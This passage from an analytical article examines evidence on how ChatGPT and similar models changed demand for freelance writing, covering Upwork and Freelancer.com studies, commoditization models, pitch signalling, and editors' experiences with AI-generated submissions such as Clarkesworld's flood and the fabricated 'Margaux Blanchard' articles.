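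Writers looking for work face the outright fall in job posts, whatever its cause, and this can also differ a great deal from the relative fall. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, posts for replaceable skills fell by only 7% outright. The researchers put the relative fall at 25% because unaffected work was growing strongly at the time, and they assume that writing and translation would otherwise have grown with it. On the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, every kind of work was shrinking, so the outright fall in writing posts, about 39% by the same averages, was larger than the 30% they attribute to ChatGPT.

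Hui and colleagues stopped counting five months after ChatGPT's release, when many clients had barely tried a chatbot, while the other studies ran for eight to eleven months. In Qiao and colleagues' data, jobs per writer fell after ChatGPT's release and fell again by about as much after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Their theory is that when ChatGPT appeared, writing had already passed the inflection point after which better AI reduces freelancers' work, but web development, where freelancers got more work after ChatGPT, had not.

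Allowing for these differences, a reasonable reading of the evidence is that demand for freelance writing fell by between a fifth and a third during 2023, relative to other online work. The 2% figure is not a credible lower bound.

### Are clients really drafting for themselves?

Researchers can't tell from a missing job post what the client did instead. The client may have used a chatbot or decided that the text wasn't worth having, as John Warner suspects some companies will.

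Teutloff and colleagues found the steepest falls in posts for "About Us" pages, down 59%, and for property writing, down 52%. In both cases the client already has the facts. The founder of a small company knows its history better than any freelancer, and an estate agent has the floor plan and the photographs. These clients used to hire freelancers mainly to structure and draft the text. The losses were also concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks, which are easy to specify in a single request.

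Demirci and colleagues measured how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with each kind of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Job posts fell most for the kinds of work where these searches rose most. Each increase of one standard deviation in searches went with about 8% fewer posts. People who search for ChatGPT don't necessarily use it to replace a freelancer, but a general slump would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

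*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) provides the closest look at clients themselves. It uses records from Ramp, a business payments firm that employs Stevens, to track what thousands of American companies paid to freelance marketplaces and to OpenAI and Anthropic between 2021 and late 2025. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none in the spring of 2025.

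That last figure overstates the fall in demand, because Stevens chose companies that were hiring freelancers in the first half of 2022, and many of them would have stopped within three years anyway. A company that needed a new website in 2022, for example, might not have needed another in 2025. We can't tell how many companies normally stop hiring without the same count for an earlier group, such as companies that were hiring in 2016, checked again in 2019.

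Stevens compared companies that had relied heavily on freelancers with those that had used them little. The heaviest users cut their spending on freelance marketplaces the most and increased their AI spending the most. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. Stevens interprets this as companies replacing freelancers with much cheaper AI. That may be right, but the ratio would also be small if most of the cuts had nothing to do with AI, for example because companies hired staff or ended projects begun during the pandemic. The heaviest users were already spending unusually large amounts in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal. The records also don't separate writing from design, programming and other freelance work.

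All of this evidence comes from marketplaces. It leaves out ghostwriters who find clients through agents, copywriters whose customers phone them directly, and jobs that come through agencies, such as the $20,000 white paper. Marketplace jobs are generally shorter and easier to describe, so the percentages above probably overstate the fall in demand for established writers with regular clients.

### Writing on ChatGPT and on Upwork in 2026

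The early estimates cover the effects of GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4, which are now very old models. The best recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), published in November. All six authors work for OpenAI or Upwork. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can prosper together, but they also have data that nobody else has.

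Chin and colleagues sampled conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts between January 2025 and June 2026 and had a model sort them into Upwork's job categories. They excluded schoolwork, conversations with no clear purpose and those that fit no category, which left about 37,000. They then compared each category's share of these conversations with its share of the jobs clients posted on Upwork.

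| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.45% | 1.27% | −0.57 points |
| Professional and business writing | 10.18% | 0.41% | −0.10 points |
| Video and animation | 1.02% | 9.98% | +1.38 points |

Content writing, which includes blog posts, articles, scripts and similar material, is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT and has become a very small part of what people hire for on Upwork. Its share of posts fell by almost a third in one year, from 1.84% to 1.27%. The report gives shares instead of numbers of posts, so the number of content-writing jobs could in principle have held steady, but only if total posts grew by about 45% that year.

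Over the longer run, the number of content-writing posts on Upwork clearly fell, declining at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Chin and colleagues also report that content writing's share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was roughly three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. This suggests that it made up about 5% of posts in early 2023, compared with 1.27% now. ChatGPT had already been out for a few months by early 2023, so even the 5% figure would leave out the first part of the decline. Chin and colleagues have no comparison group and make no causal claim, so these figures don't isolate the effect of AI. But they do count against the idea that the early fall was temporary.

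It isn't clear that many of the lost jobs have come back in another form, such as improving drafts that clients produce with a model. Among Upwork posts that involved AI in some way, the share of tasks concerned with AI-generated written content shrank between 2023 and 2025, while video production and marketing automation grew. Editing and proofreading, which Upwork lists as a separate category, was not among the 15 categories that lost the most share in the latest year, so it may be holding up better than content writing.

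The first two columns of the table do not show how many jobs were lost. The datasets are not matched, so Chin and colleagues cannot tell whether anyone who drafted an article with ChatGPT had ever hired a writer or would have done so. Their sample also includes personal conversations, and someone who asks for a funny poem about a colleague's retirement would not have hired a writer on Upwork for it. Much of what people write with ChatGPT is probably writing they used to do themselves, sometimes badly, or go without.

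Chin and colleagues then tested whether freelance work in general shrinks where ChatGPT use is high. For each of 63 categories, they divided its share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023, and checked whether its share of posts had since grown or shrunk. The result fitted simple substitution in 43 categories, with heavy ChatGPT use accompanying a shrinking share of posts or light use accompanying a growing one. If ChatGPT use and the change in share were unrelated, roughly half the categories would fit, so 43 is more than chance would normally produce.

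The other 20 categories did not fit this pattern. Six gained share on Upwork despite heavy ChatGPT use, which could mean that AI made that work more worth buying. Fourteen lost share even though people seldom used ChatGPT for it. Some of the 14 may not fit because the measure covers only individual ChatGPT accounts. Web development, for example, made up less than half a percent of the conversations but lost more share on Upwork over the latest year than any other category. Much of programmers' AI use happens in specialised coding tools, which the sample leaves out. Clients' needs and other software also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

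The report's summary emphasises these exceptions and says that there is no simple pattern of substitution. That is fair for freelance work as a whole, but the report uses content writing as its example of substitution, and suggests that people now draft blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions that they would otherwise have commissioned. Confirming this would require tracking the same clients across both services, but Upwork holds the records for one and OpenAI for the other.

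## Whether skilled and experienced freelancers are protected

Demand for freelance writing fell by roughly a fifth to a third in 2023, but this average does not show which writers lost work. If LLMs replace only low-quality writing, writers with long records and satisfied clients should have kept getting about as much work as before.

### How a model makes writers interchangeable

In an early experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave randomly chosen people access to ChatGPT for professional writing tasks. Those people became more productive and wrote better text. The weaker writers improved more than the stronger ones, which narrowed the gap between them. Economists call this compression.

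Suppose a client would give one freelancer's unaided drafts 5 out of 10 and another's 8. With a model's help, the scores rise to 7.5 and 8.5. The gap has shrunk from three points to one, so a client who once had good reason to pay double for the stronger freelancer now gets much less for the extra money. Strong writers can therefore lose work to weaker writers who use a model, as well as to clients who use one themselves.

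Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, turn this idea into a model. Commoditization is a change after which buyers treat workers as interchangeable and choose more by price. In the model, a job's output is

output = z^s × ω^(1 − s)

where ω is the worker's skill, z is the quality of the employer's technology, and *s* is the share of the job's tasks that the technology has standardised, so that any worker does them equally well. When *s* is 0, a worker who is twice as skilled produces twice as much. If LLMs standardised structuring, drafting and polishing, which are three of the seven writing tasks, *s* would be 3/7. The more skilled worker would then produce only 2^(4/7), or about 1.49, times as much. For someone like the white-paper freelancer, who did little besides those tasks, *s* is close to 1 and skill makes almost no difference.

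Fukui and colleagues distinguish commoditization from automation, in which a machine takes over a task and the employer no longer needs the worker. Under commoditization, the employer still needs a worker, but almost anyone can do the job. One of their examples is warehouse work, where workers once had to remember where products were and now follow directions from a handheld device.

Their explanation of falling wages assumes that employers have lasting jobs to refill, but a client who wants one article has no such job. The formula for output doesn't depend on that assumption. A client with 40 bidders who would all deliver much the same text can take the cheapest. Freelance writing could easily suffer from both changes, with some clients drafting for themselves and the rest choosing writers by price.

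### Writers with better records

Hui and colleagues tested whether a good record protected writers, editors and proofreaders on Upwork in the first five months after ChatGPT's release. They used six measures: the number of past jobs, past earnings, the skill level past clients had asked for, the hourly rate, the success rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. On every measure, freelancers who scored higher had larger falls in both jobs and earnings, although only eight of the twelve estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimated fall for freelancers with the badge was more than twice the fall for those without it.

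INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, overstates this finding about a hundredfold. It quotes Hui as saying that each 1% of additional past earnings brought a further 0.5% drop in job opportunities and a 1.7% drop in monthly income. The paper's own text contains the same error. If that were right, a freelancer who had earned 60% more than a colleague would lose more than their entire income. The 0.5% and 1.7% drops actually apply to freelancers who had earned about 2.7 times as much, because the analysis measures past earnings on a scale much like a logarithm, where one unit is a difference of that size.

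Even the corrected numbers don't show that better freelancers lost a larger share of their work. The analysis measures jobs on the same log-like scale, which barely registers losses among people who seldom work. If a busy freelancer goes from four jobs a month to three, and an occasional one goes from working four months a year to three, with one job in each, both lose a quarter of their work. But the busy freelancer's score drops by 0.28, and the occasional one's by an average of 0.07. Even if the busy freelancer lost only a tenth of their work, their score would drop by 0.10, which is still more than the occasional one's.

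The study shows that top freelancers lost work, which contradicts the strict claim that good writers keep theirs. It doesn't establish whether top freelancers lost a larger share of their work than other writers did, or a somewhat smaller one. In the paper, Hui and colleagues call the evidence that top freelancers suffered more "suggestive", but in their later article for Brookings they state it as a finding.

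Hui and colleagues offer compression as one possible reason, along with two others. Better freelancers may do different kinds of jobs that are easier to replace. They also charge more per job and did not cut their prices significantly after the release, so their clients had the most to save by switching to a chatbot. The researchers could not see which freelancers used AI or what clients had asked for, so they could not separate these explanations.

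### What gets a freelancer hired

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines whether clients still choose freelancers for their human capital, meaning the education, experience, skill and reputation that make a worker more productive or more trusted. The study uses the profiles of 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022, and the 2.26 million contracts they worked on between January 2021 and March 2026.

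They divide what a client sees on a profile into four blocks. Self-presentation is mainly the freelancer's own title, description and list of skills. Credentials are education, past employment and a portfolio. Reputation consists of past contracts, clients' comments, ratings and badges. Price is the posted hourly rate. For each quarter, a statistical model uses these blocks to predict each freelancer's demand, defined as the logarithm of one plus the number of new contracts. Siddiq and Zhang then split each prediction into parts:

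predicted demand = average demand + self-presentation + credentials + reputation + price

Each of the last four terms is how much that block raises or lowers the prediction for one freelancer. To calculate it, the researchers fit the model with all 16 possible combinations of blocks and average how much the prediction changes when they add that block. Suppose average demand is 0.65. If a freelancer's reviews add 0.30, their credentials add 0.05, their description subtracts 0.10 and their rate adds 0.02, their predicted demand is 0.92. The model explains only about a third of the variation between freelancers. It leaves out cover letters and the order of search results, which also affect who gets hired.

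The last step is a difference-in-differences comparison of more and less exposed kinds of work. The table compares translation, the most exposed category, with one that has no exposure.

| | Whole period after ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
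| Lead of strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of expensive freelancers over cheap ones | −3.2% | −7.9% |

The second and third rows are less direct evidence of commoditization than they look, because their percentages refer to predicted contracts, not to how important human capital is for predicting who gets hired. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* instead describes them as a fall of about 7.8% in that importance. In the most exposed work, the three human-capital blocks together lowered predicted demand by 7.8%, and price raised it by 1.1%. The four blocks have to add up to the prediction, so together they roughly match the 7.0% fall in contracts in the first row.

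Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that falling demand mechanically produces the total, but they argue that its breakdown is still informative because price moved in the opposite direction. They also point out that credentials and reputation declined along with self-presentation. If clients had merely stopped trusting descriptions that anyone can now polish with a chatbot, degrees and reviews should have held their value.

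This pattern could also arise because a profile reveals what kind of work a freelancer does. Suppose clients judge copywriters exactly as they did in 2022 but post half as many copywriting jobs. The words "experienced copywriter" would then predict fewer contracts, so the contribution of self-presentation would fall even though clients value experience as much as before. Past job titles and contract names also identify copywriters, so the contribution of credentials and reputation would fall too. An hourly rate reveals much less about a person's field, so the contribution of price would change little. So these two rows can't establish that clients care less about skill.

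The last two rows are a better test because they compare freelancers with one another. Profiles count as strong if they are in the top half by how much their three human-capital blocks raised predicted demand before ChatGPT. Their lead shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the latest year. The row on expensive freelancers shows that demand moved towards cheaper ones, which helps clarify what a bigger role for price would mean. Expensive freelancers would have gained if clients had begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality.

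The problem with log-like scales also applies here. Freelancers with strong profiles started with far more work, so an equal percentage loss for everyone would shrink their lead. This is less of a problem when comparing freelancers by price, because expensive and cheap freelancers started with more similar amounts of work. The recent shift towards cheaper freelancers is therefore the study's most convincing sign of commoditization.

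The evidence that strong profiles and expensive freelancers lost more of their lead in more exposed kinds of work is still not very firm. Siddiq and Zhang randomly reassigned the exposure scores among 102 kinds of work 2,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large as the real ones. For the lead of strong profiles, 35% of the random assignments did so over the whole period and 17% in the latest year. For the lead of expensive freelancers, the figures were 41% and 12%. The two results together are harder to dismiss, because only 4.4% of the random assignments shrank both leads by at least as much over the whole period, and only 0.5% in the latest year.

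The data also have gaps that could affect the comparison:

- **Departed freelancers.** Anyone who closed their account before March 2026 is missing. If struggling beginners left in greater numbers than established freelancers, the weak half now consists mainly of survivors, and the lead of the strong half would seem to shrink.
- **Profiles from one date.** Apart from reputation, which the researchers rebuilt for each quarter, the profiles show what freelancers displayed in March 2026 and not what clients saw in 2021. This probably matters little for degrees and past jobs. Rates seem fairly stable too, since the hourly pay of a typical freelancer varied much less over time than pay varied between freelancers.
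- **Contracts instead of money.** A writer who gives up ten $200 articles for one $5,000 project appears to have lost nine contracts.
- **A questionable comparison group.** The exposure scores put graphic design at zero and most software development at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI had changed both fields considerably by 2026, so the comparison may understate what happened in exposed work.

### Strong writers and expert writers

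The figures in the table cover every kind of freelance work on Upwork, and the largest are for translators. Most writing has an exposure score of 0.615, compared with 0.8 for translation. If the effect grows in proportion to exposure, as the analysis assumes, strong writers' lead shrank by about 5% over the whole period and 8% in the latest year. These two figures are extrapolations, because Siddiq and Zhang give no separate estimate for writers.

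They also give the same score to grant proposals, academic writing, advertising copy and blog posts. A grant writer who knows what a medical research funder wants therefore gets the same exposure score as someone who writes listicles. Hui and colleagues also treat writing as a single field.

Neither study can show whether a freelancer's good record comes from expertise, style or reliability. If graceful prose has lost much of its value, strong freelancers would do worse on average even if expertise, such as a medical writer's knowledge of drug trials, is worth as much as before.

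These studies count against the claim that only weak writers are at risk, since writers with good records lost work too. They are compatible with a shift to expertise but do not directly support it. A direct test would compare the later earnings of specialists and generalists who had similar ratings and rates before ChatGPT.

### Moving to other work

Freelancers can also change what they bid for, which contract counts only partly reflect. In *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) studied the bids of freelancers already working on a large platform when ChatGPT came out. According to Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the data cover 312,143 freelancers, and established ones submitted 51% to 62% fewer bids after the release. Some of that drop is probably ordinary turnover, because people already on a site can only stay or leave.

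Freelancers in fields where demand fell, such as copywriting and translation, tended to switch to other kinds of work or leave the platform. Those in fields where more competitors arrived, such as software and data analysis, stayed in their field but bid on lower-paid jobs, with a smaller share of their bids going to contracts worth more than $1,000. Manav Raj, one of the researchers, told the magazine that AI may be letting lower-skilled people compete with higher-skilled ones, which would explain why higher-skilled freelancers now apply for a wider range of jobs.

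*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* (2026), the version accepted by the journal *Organization Science*, has a more encouraging result. Freelancers with more exposure to AI left their old fields but also shifted their bids towards higher-value contracts. The two versions don't necessarily contradict each other, because the earlier one groups freelancers by changes in demand and competition and the later one by exposure. However, highly skilled freelancers were less likely than others to move upmarket or change fields. The researchers attribute this to the greater difficulty of adjusting, since years of experience in one field count for less in another.

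Freelancers who bid for larger contracts also may not win them. The average bid rises whenever low-paying job posts disappear, even if no writer has become more ambitious or won new work.

Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT made programming easier to enter and that some freelancers moved into it, with highly skilled ones contributing disproportionately. This seems to conflict with the finding that skilled freelancers tend to stay put, though the studies may define skill differently. A copywriter who protects their income by becoming a programmer is not evidence that writing skill kept its value. Programming may not have protected these freelancers for long either, since web development's share of Upwork posts has shrunk.

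### Larger budgets for AI-related projects

In *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025), Upwork accepts that AI is replacing some content writing and copywriting, but says the jobs that disappear are the "lowest-value, most transactional" ones. It expects freelancers in these fields to move up into content strategy and creative direction. The report's trends cover whole categories and don't separate large writing contracts from small ones, so they don't show whether the best-paid writing work has declined.

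The same report says that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than others. Much of that work is building AI software, which pays well for reasons unrelated to writing. It is fairer to compare AI-related jobs with other jobs in the same category, as Chin and colleagues do for posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving a model's output.

| AI-related posts compared with other posts | Simple difference | Same category and month |
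|---|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | about +70% | about +52% |
| Posted hourly rate | about +9% | about +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days, hourly contracts | – | about +41% |

Within a category, clients offer only 1.5% more per hour for AI-related work but buy 41% more hours, so a freelancer would earn about 43% more from the contract, nearly all of it by working longer. Chin and colleagues conclude that the larger fixed budgets probably also reflect larger projects more than better pay. Larger projects can still benefit freelancers by reducing the unpaid time they spend looking for work.

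Probably few writers share in this. The 52% is an average across all categories, and Chin and colleagues give no separate figure for writing. Building chatbots and machine-learning models was the largest group of tasks in AI-related posts in 2025, at 17.8%, while written content was a shrinking part of such work. Earlier Upwork research summarised in the report found that simple jobs done with AI were becoming more common but less lucrative, while demand grew for complex services that include supervising and correcting a model's output. A writer who can plan a marketing campaign, run the software and answer for the results may well find larger contracts, but a writer with a good record who is hired only to tidy up a chatbot's blog posts is probably still doing the simpler kind of job.

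## How cheap fluency weakens writing as evidence of ability

Clients usually have to choose a writer before they see the work. An editor can't observe whether a stranger checks facts or understands tax law, so the editor looks for a signal, which is visible evidence of such qualities. For freelance journalists, the usual signal is the pitch, a short proposal for an article. LLMs let almost anyone write a good pitch, so capable writers could lose work even if clients value capability as much as ever.

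### Why a good pitch used to mean something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why people believe some signals and ignore others. Economists have mostly applied the theory to education, but it fits pitches well. An editor learns something from a good pitch only if it costs a weak writer more to produce than a strong one. If *R* is what sending a good pitch is worth to a writer, the condition is:

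strong writer's cost < *R* < weak writer's cost

Sending a good pitch is then worthwhile only for strong writers, so only they do it, and the editor is right to treat one as a sign of ability.

Suppose a magazine has five commissions to give, each worth $400 to the writer after subtracting the cost of doing the work. A hundred writers want one, and 20 are strong. A strong writer knows the subject and can write a good pitch in two hours, which costs $50 at $25 an hour. A weak writer would need eight hours, or $200. If only the strong writers pitch, each has a one in four chance of a commission, so the expected return from a pitch, *R*, is $100. A weak writer who joined them would spend $200 for an expected return of about $95.

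Suppose a model can write an equally good pitch for anyone for $1. All 100 writers send one, and the editor, who can't tell them apart, picks five at random. *R* falls to $20, which is still far more than a pitch costs, so everybody keeps pitching. The editor reads five times as many pitches and gets, on average, one strong writer instead of five. A strong writer's expected gain falls from $50 to $19, and a weak writer's rises from nothing to $19.

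Good pitches become weaker evidence of ability because the model closes the gap between what they cost a strong writer and what they cost a weak one. If the model had cut the strong writer's cost to $10 and the weak writer's to $150, the editor could have judged ability from good pitches as well as before.

### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) tested whether written applications worked this way on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers there receive about 60 applications within minutes, so even a little information beyond the price is valuable.

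The researchers collected about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM grade about 1.6 million of the proposals on nine questions. Five covered whether the applicant had read and understood the particular job, and a proposal nearly identical to the applicant's earlier ones got no credit on those five. The other four covered grammar, tone, skills and experience.

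Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15. Even before ChatGPT, employers rewarded attention more than polish, since scores on the four general questions, including the one on grammar, had no statistically detectable effect on hiring.

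Galdin and Silbert also measured how long applicants took between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half. Before ChatGPT, applicants who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, time spent still predicted a five-star job but the quality of the proposal didn't, so employers could no longer identify the more diligent freelancers from their proposals.

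The researchers estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by simulating a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. More able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less when employers had mainly price left to compare.

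These simulated figures describe an extreme case. Real employers still gave tailored proposals some weight in 2024, and the simulation assumes that employers find no new ways to judge applicants. Galdin and Silbert also infer ability indirectly, from applicants' effort and what they charged. Their finding that reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3% of the differences in ability therefore doesn't mean that reviews are useless. In the same data, a better reputation score still predicted five-star work after ChatGPT's release, and the value employers placed on a one-standard-deviation increase in that score rose from about $28 to $46.

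### Careful applicants lose too

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effect of a button that writes a tailored cover letter, which the same site gave to members on its more expensive plans in April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million bids for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs. The button greatly increased keyword overlap between letters and job posts, and freelancers who had previously tailored their letters least gained the most from having access to it.

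After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with getting a job offer disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before adjusted more than those who hadn't.

Freelancers who didn't use the button also suffered. The link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply weakened by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the button. Some of these freelancers may have used ChatGPT instead. The larger drop for letters written with the button suggests that employers could sometimes recognise them. But the site didn't tell employers who had used it, and they gave less weight to tailoring even in letters written without it.

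Effort still had some value, though. Freelancers sent more than three quarters of the generated letters within a minute. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average chance was 0.44%. Freelancers may have spent that time on the jobs that suited them best, so editing may explain only part of the difference.

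Employers relied on reputation instead, giving it 22% more weight when deciding whom to contact. Pay and the share of jobs filled did not visibly change. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which mainly changes who gets hired, because a site can fill as many jobs as before with different people. Cui and colleagues have no comparison market for these overall changes, and GPT-4 came out only a month before the button, so the changes may reflect language models in general.

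Neither study looks at writing jobs in particular. A programmer's cover letter is separate from the code they would be hired to write, but a writer's pitch is also a sample of their work. If a client wants only fluent text, and the writer will use the same model on the job, a generated pitch is a fair sample of what the client will get. It misleads a client who is paying for more than fluent text, such as reporting or knowledge of a field.

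### Telling experts from novices

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested whether readers can detect that kind of knowledge. In 2023 they recruited 343 jobseekers and entrepreneurs. Each jobseeker had experience in either data science or management consulting, but not both, and each entrepreneur in either retail or education. Everyone wrote pitches for both fields, as an expert in one and a pretender in the other, first without ChatGPT and then with it.

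The readers were 801 people with experience hiring or investing in those fields. Each read eight pitches, knew which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer had real experience.

ChatGPT made readers worse at telling which writers were experts, increasing screening errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. Their average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert was 45% with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT also raised the average amount they would pay for an independent check, such as a background investigation, by about $2, from $37.

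The loss is small, partly because readers judged expertise poorly even without ChatGPT. Over the whole experiment, the paper's counts imply that readers gave real experts an average chance of about 47% of being experts, and novices about 43%. Their average squared error, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have done better, with an error of 0.25. The increases of 4% to 9% come from two other measures, the uncertainty of the readers' estimates and the logarithm of the squared error, which gives more weight to changes among small errors.

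Even before LLMs, a short pitch was poor evidence of specialist knowledge, such as a medical writer's understanding of drug trials. That expertise may be at least as valuable as before.

### When a model makes writing more informative

Cowgill and colleagues describe a pitch with a simple sum:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + help from the model + chance

If novices get more help than experts, pitches become more alike and readers learn less from them, while the reverse happens if experts get more help. In the experiment, novices gained more among writers from English-speaking countries, and readers' errors rose by nearly a fifth. Among writers from other countries, experts gained more and readers' errors fell by about a sixth, even though these pitches also became more alike. These figures use the logarithm of the squared error, and readers' uncertainty didn't differ clearly between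 the two groups.

The researchers suggest that expertise helps people direct the model. Someone who has spent a career in education may know the field's English terms despite writing poor English, and can use them to get a much better pitch out of ChatGPT than a novice whose English is equally poor.

*Writing Is Not Thinking* (Fourie, 2026) similarly argues that polished prose may be becoming a weaker guide to the quality of academic research, except where poor English once hid good evidence. Fourie's example is a researcher with good data who needs three hours to write a page that a native speaker could write in one, and whose reviewers still complain about the language. Once a model has corrected the English, reviewers can judge the evidence.

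Fourie does not expect fluent prose to become a bad sign. If researchers use models because English is hard for them, and that difficulty is unrelated to the quality of their evidence, then their evidence should be average overall. Their papers would make fluency less informative, but couldn't make fluent papers worse than average. That would happen only if authors with weak evidence used models more than others do. Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed preprints and found that complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in most manuscripts but a lower one in those flagged as AI-assisted. Fourie gives this finding little weight because the flagging software makes errors that depend on writing style.

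An experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers supports the hopeful side of this argument. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave some of the jobseekers software that helped them write their résumés. Employers hired people in this group 8% more often and showed no sign of being less satisfied with them. The researchers conclude that clear writing helps employers see a candidate's ability, rather than being a signal of it.

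That result may differ from those on Freelancer.com because the tools did different things. The résumé software mainly corrected spelling and grammar, according to Cui and colleagues, so it couldn't help applicants fake interest in a particular job. Correct grammar hadn't worked as a signal on Freelancer.com anyway. Removing errors seems to do clients little harm, and it helps people who know something but write English badly. The writers who could lose most are native speakers whose main advantage was writing better English than others.

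### What happened to editors

The work of writing a story used to limit how many an editor received. Within three months of ChatGPT's release, that limit no longer protected *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023) calls "a launchpad for award-winning writers". Newser reports that the magazine had been used to about 10 plagiarised submissions a month. It banned about 120 senders in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February, then closed to submissions.

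In a post quoted by Willison (2023), the magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, said he had talked to other editors and thought well-paying magazines that were always open to submissions were hit hardest. Websites promoting "write for money" schemes tend to send people to these magazines.

Many of these stories were obviously generated, so the editors' problem was volume more than deception. Clarke considered AI detectors unreliable and thought that charging for submissions would exclude too many legitimate authors, according to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023). A fee does make submitting more expensive, but it charges good and bad writers the same and is hardest on those with little money. Gizmodo reports that Clarke planned to reopen submissions with some ideas for reducing the problem but no solution.

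Articles published under the name "Margaux Blanchard" were good enough to deceive several publications. In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette revealed that several outlets had removed articles under that name because they appeared to be generated fiction (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*). TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* reports that six publications had run the byline. Wired's article, about couples who marry in online spaces such as the game Minecraft, quoted people who do not appear to exist.

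Wired's managers later wrote that the pitch couldn't have been better "if you built it in a lab". The writer answered the editor's notes promptly and politely. Wired became suspicious only after publication, when the writer couldn't supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* gives the full account.

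Wired admitted that the article had received neither a proper fact-check nor a senior editor's review, although first-time contributors should generally get both. It said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat. Other editors described checks that they make before commissioning anything:

- One asked "Blanchard" for a reporting plan and described a made-up example of the kind of person to interview. The reply promised an interview with that made-up person. This editor now recommends searching online for a few of the sources a writer proposes.
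- Sophia Epstein, who used to edit the technology magazine *Digital Frontier*, started asking writers for identification from their interviewees.

The problem is much wider than one byline. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes a desk head at a large British tabloid who described "a blizzard" of AI-generated pitches.

Some evidence that looks hard to produce is easier for a dishonest writer than for an honest one. *Journalists Have Been Turning Into AI Slop For Years*, an essay by a freelancer who writes seven or eight articles a week to make a living, discusses another suspected case of fabrication and points out that a pitch with quotes already in it has a great advantage. Few honest freelancers can afford to do interviews before anyone has agreed to pay them. Real quotes may take an honest reporter days of work, while invented ones take none, so Spence's condition is reversed until the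 editor contacts the people quoted. In such cases, an impressive pitch could become a bad sign, because dishonest writers have the most to gain from generating one.

### What can replace the pitch, and who loses by it

A track record is the easiest substitute. Employers on Freelancer.com quickly gave it more weight, although clients on Upwork seem to have given credentials and reputation less. A track record can also be faked. When one editor asked "Blanchard" for earlier work, the reply contained two academic papers with that name pasted over the real authors' names. The same editor admitted that bylines from well-known publications might have been convincing, so a magazine that mistakenly publishes a fake writer can help that writer deceive other editors.

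On Freelancer.com, freelancers who had not yet been hired sent 12.5% of the applications for the coding jobs before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. More newcomers were competing for work just as employers began to rely more on reviews, which newcomers don't have.

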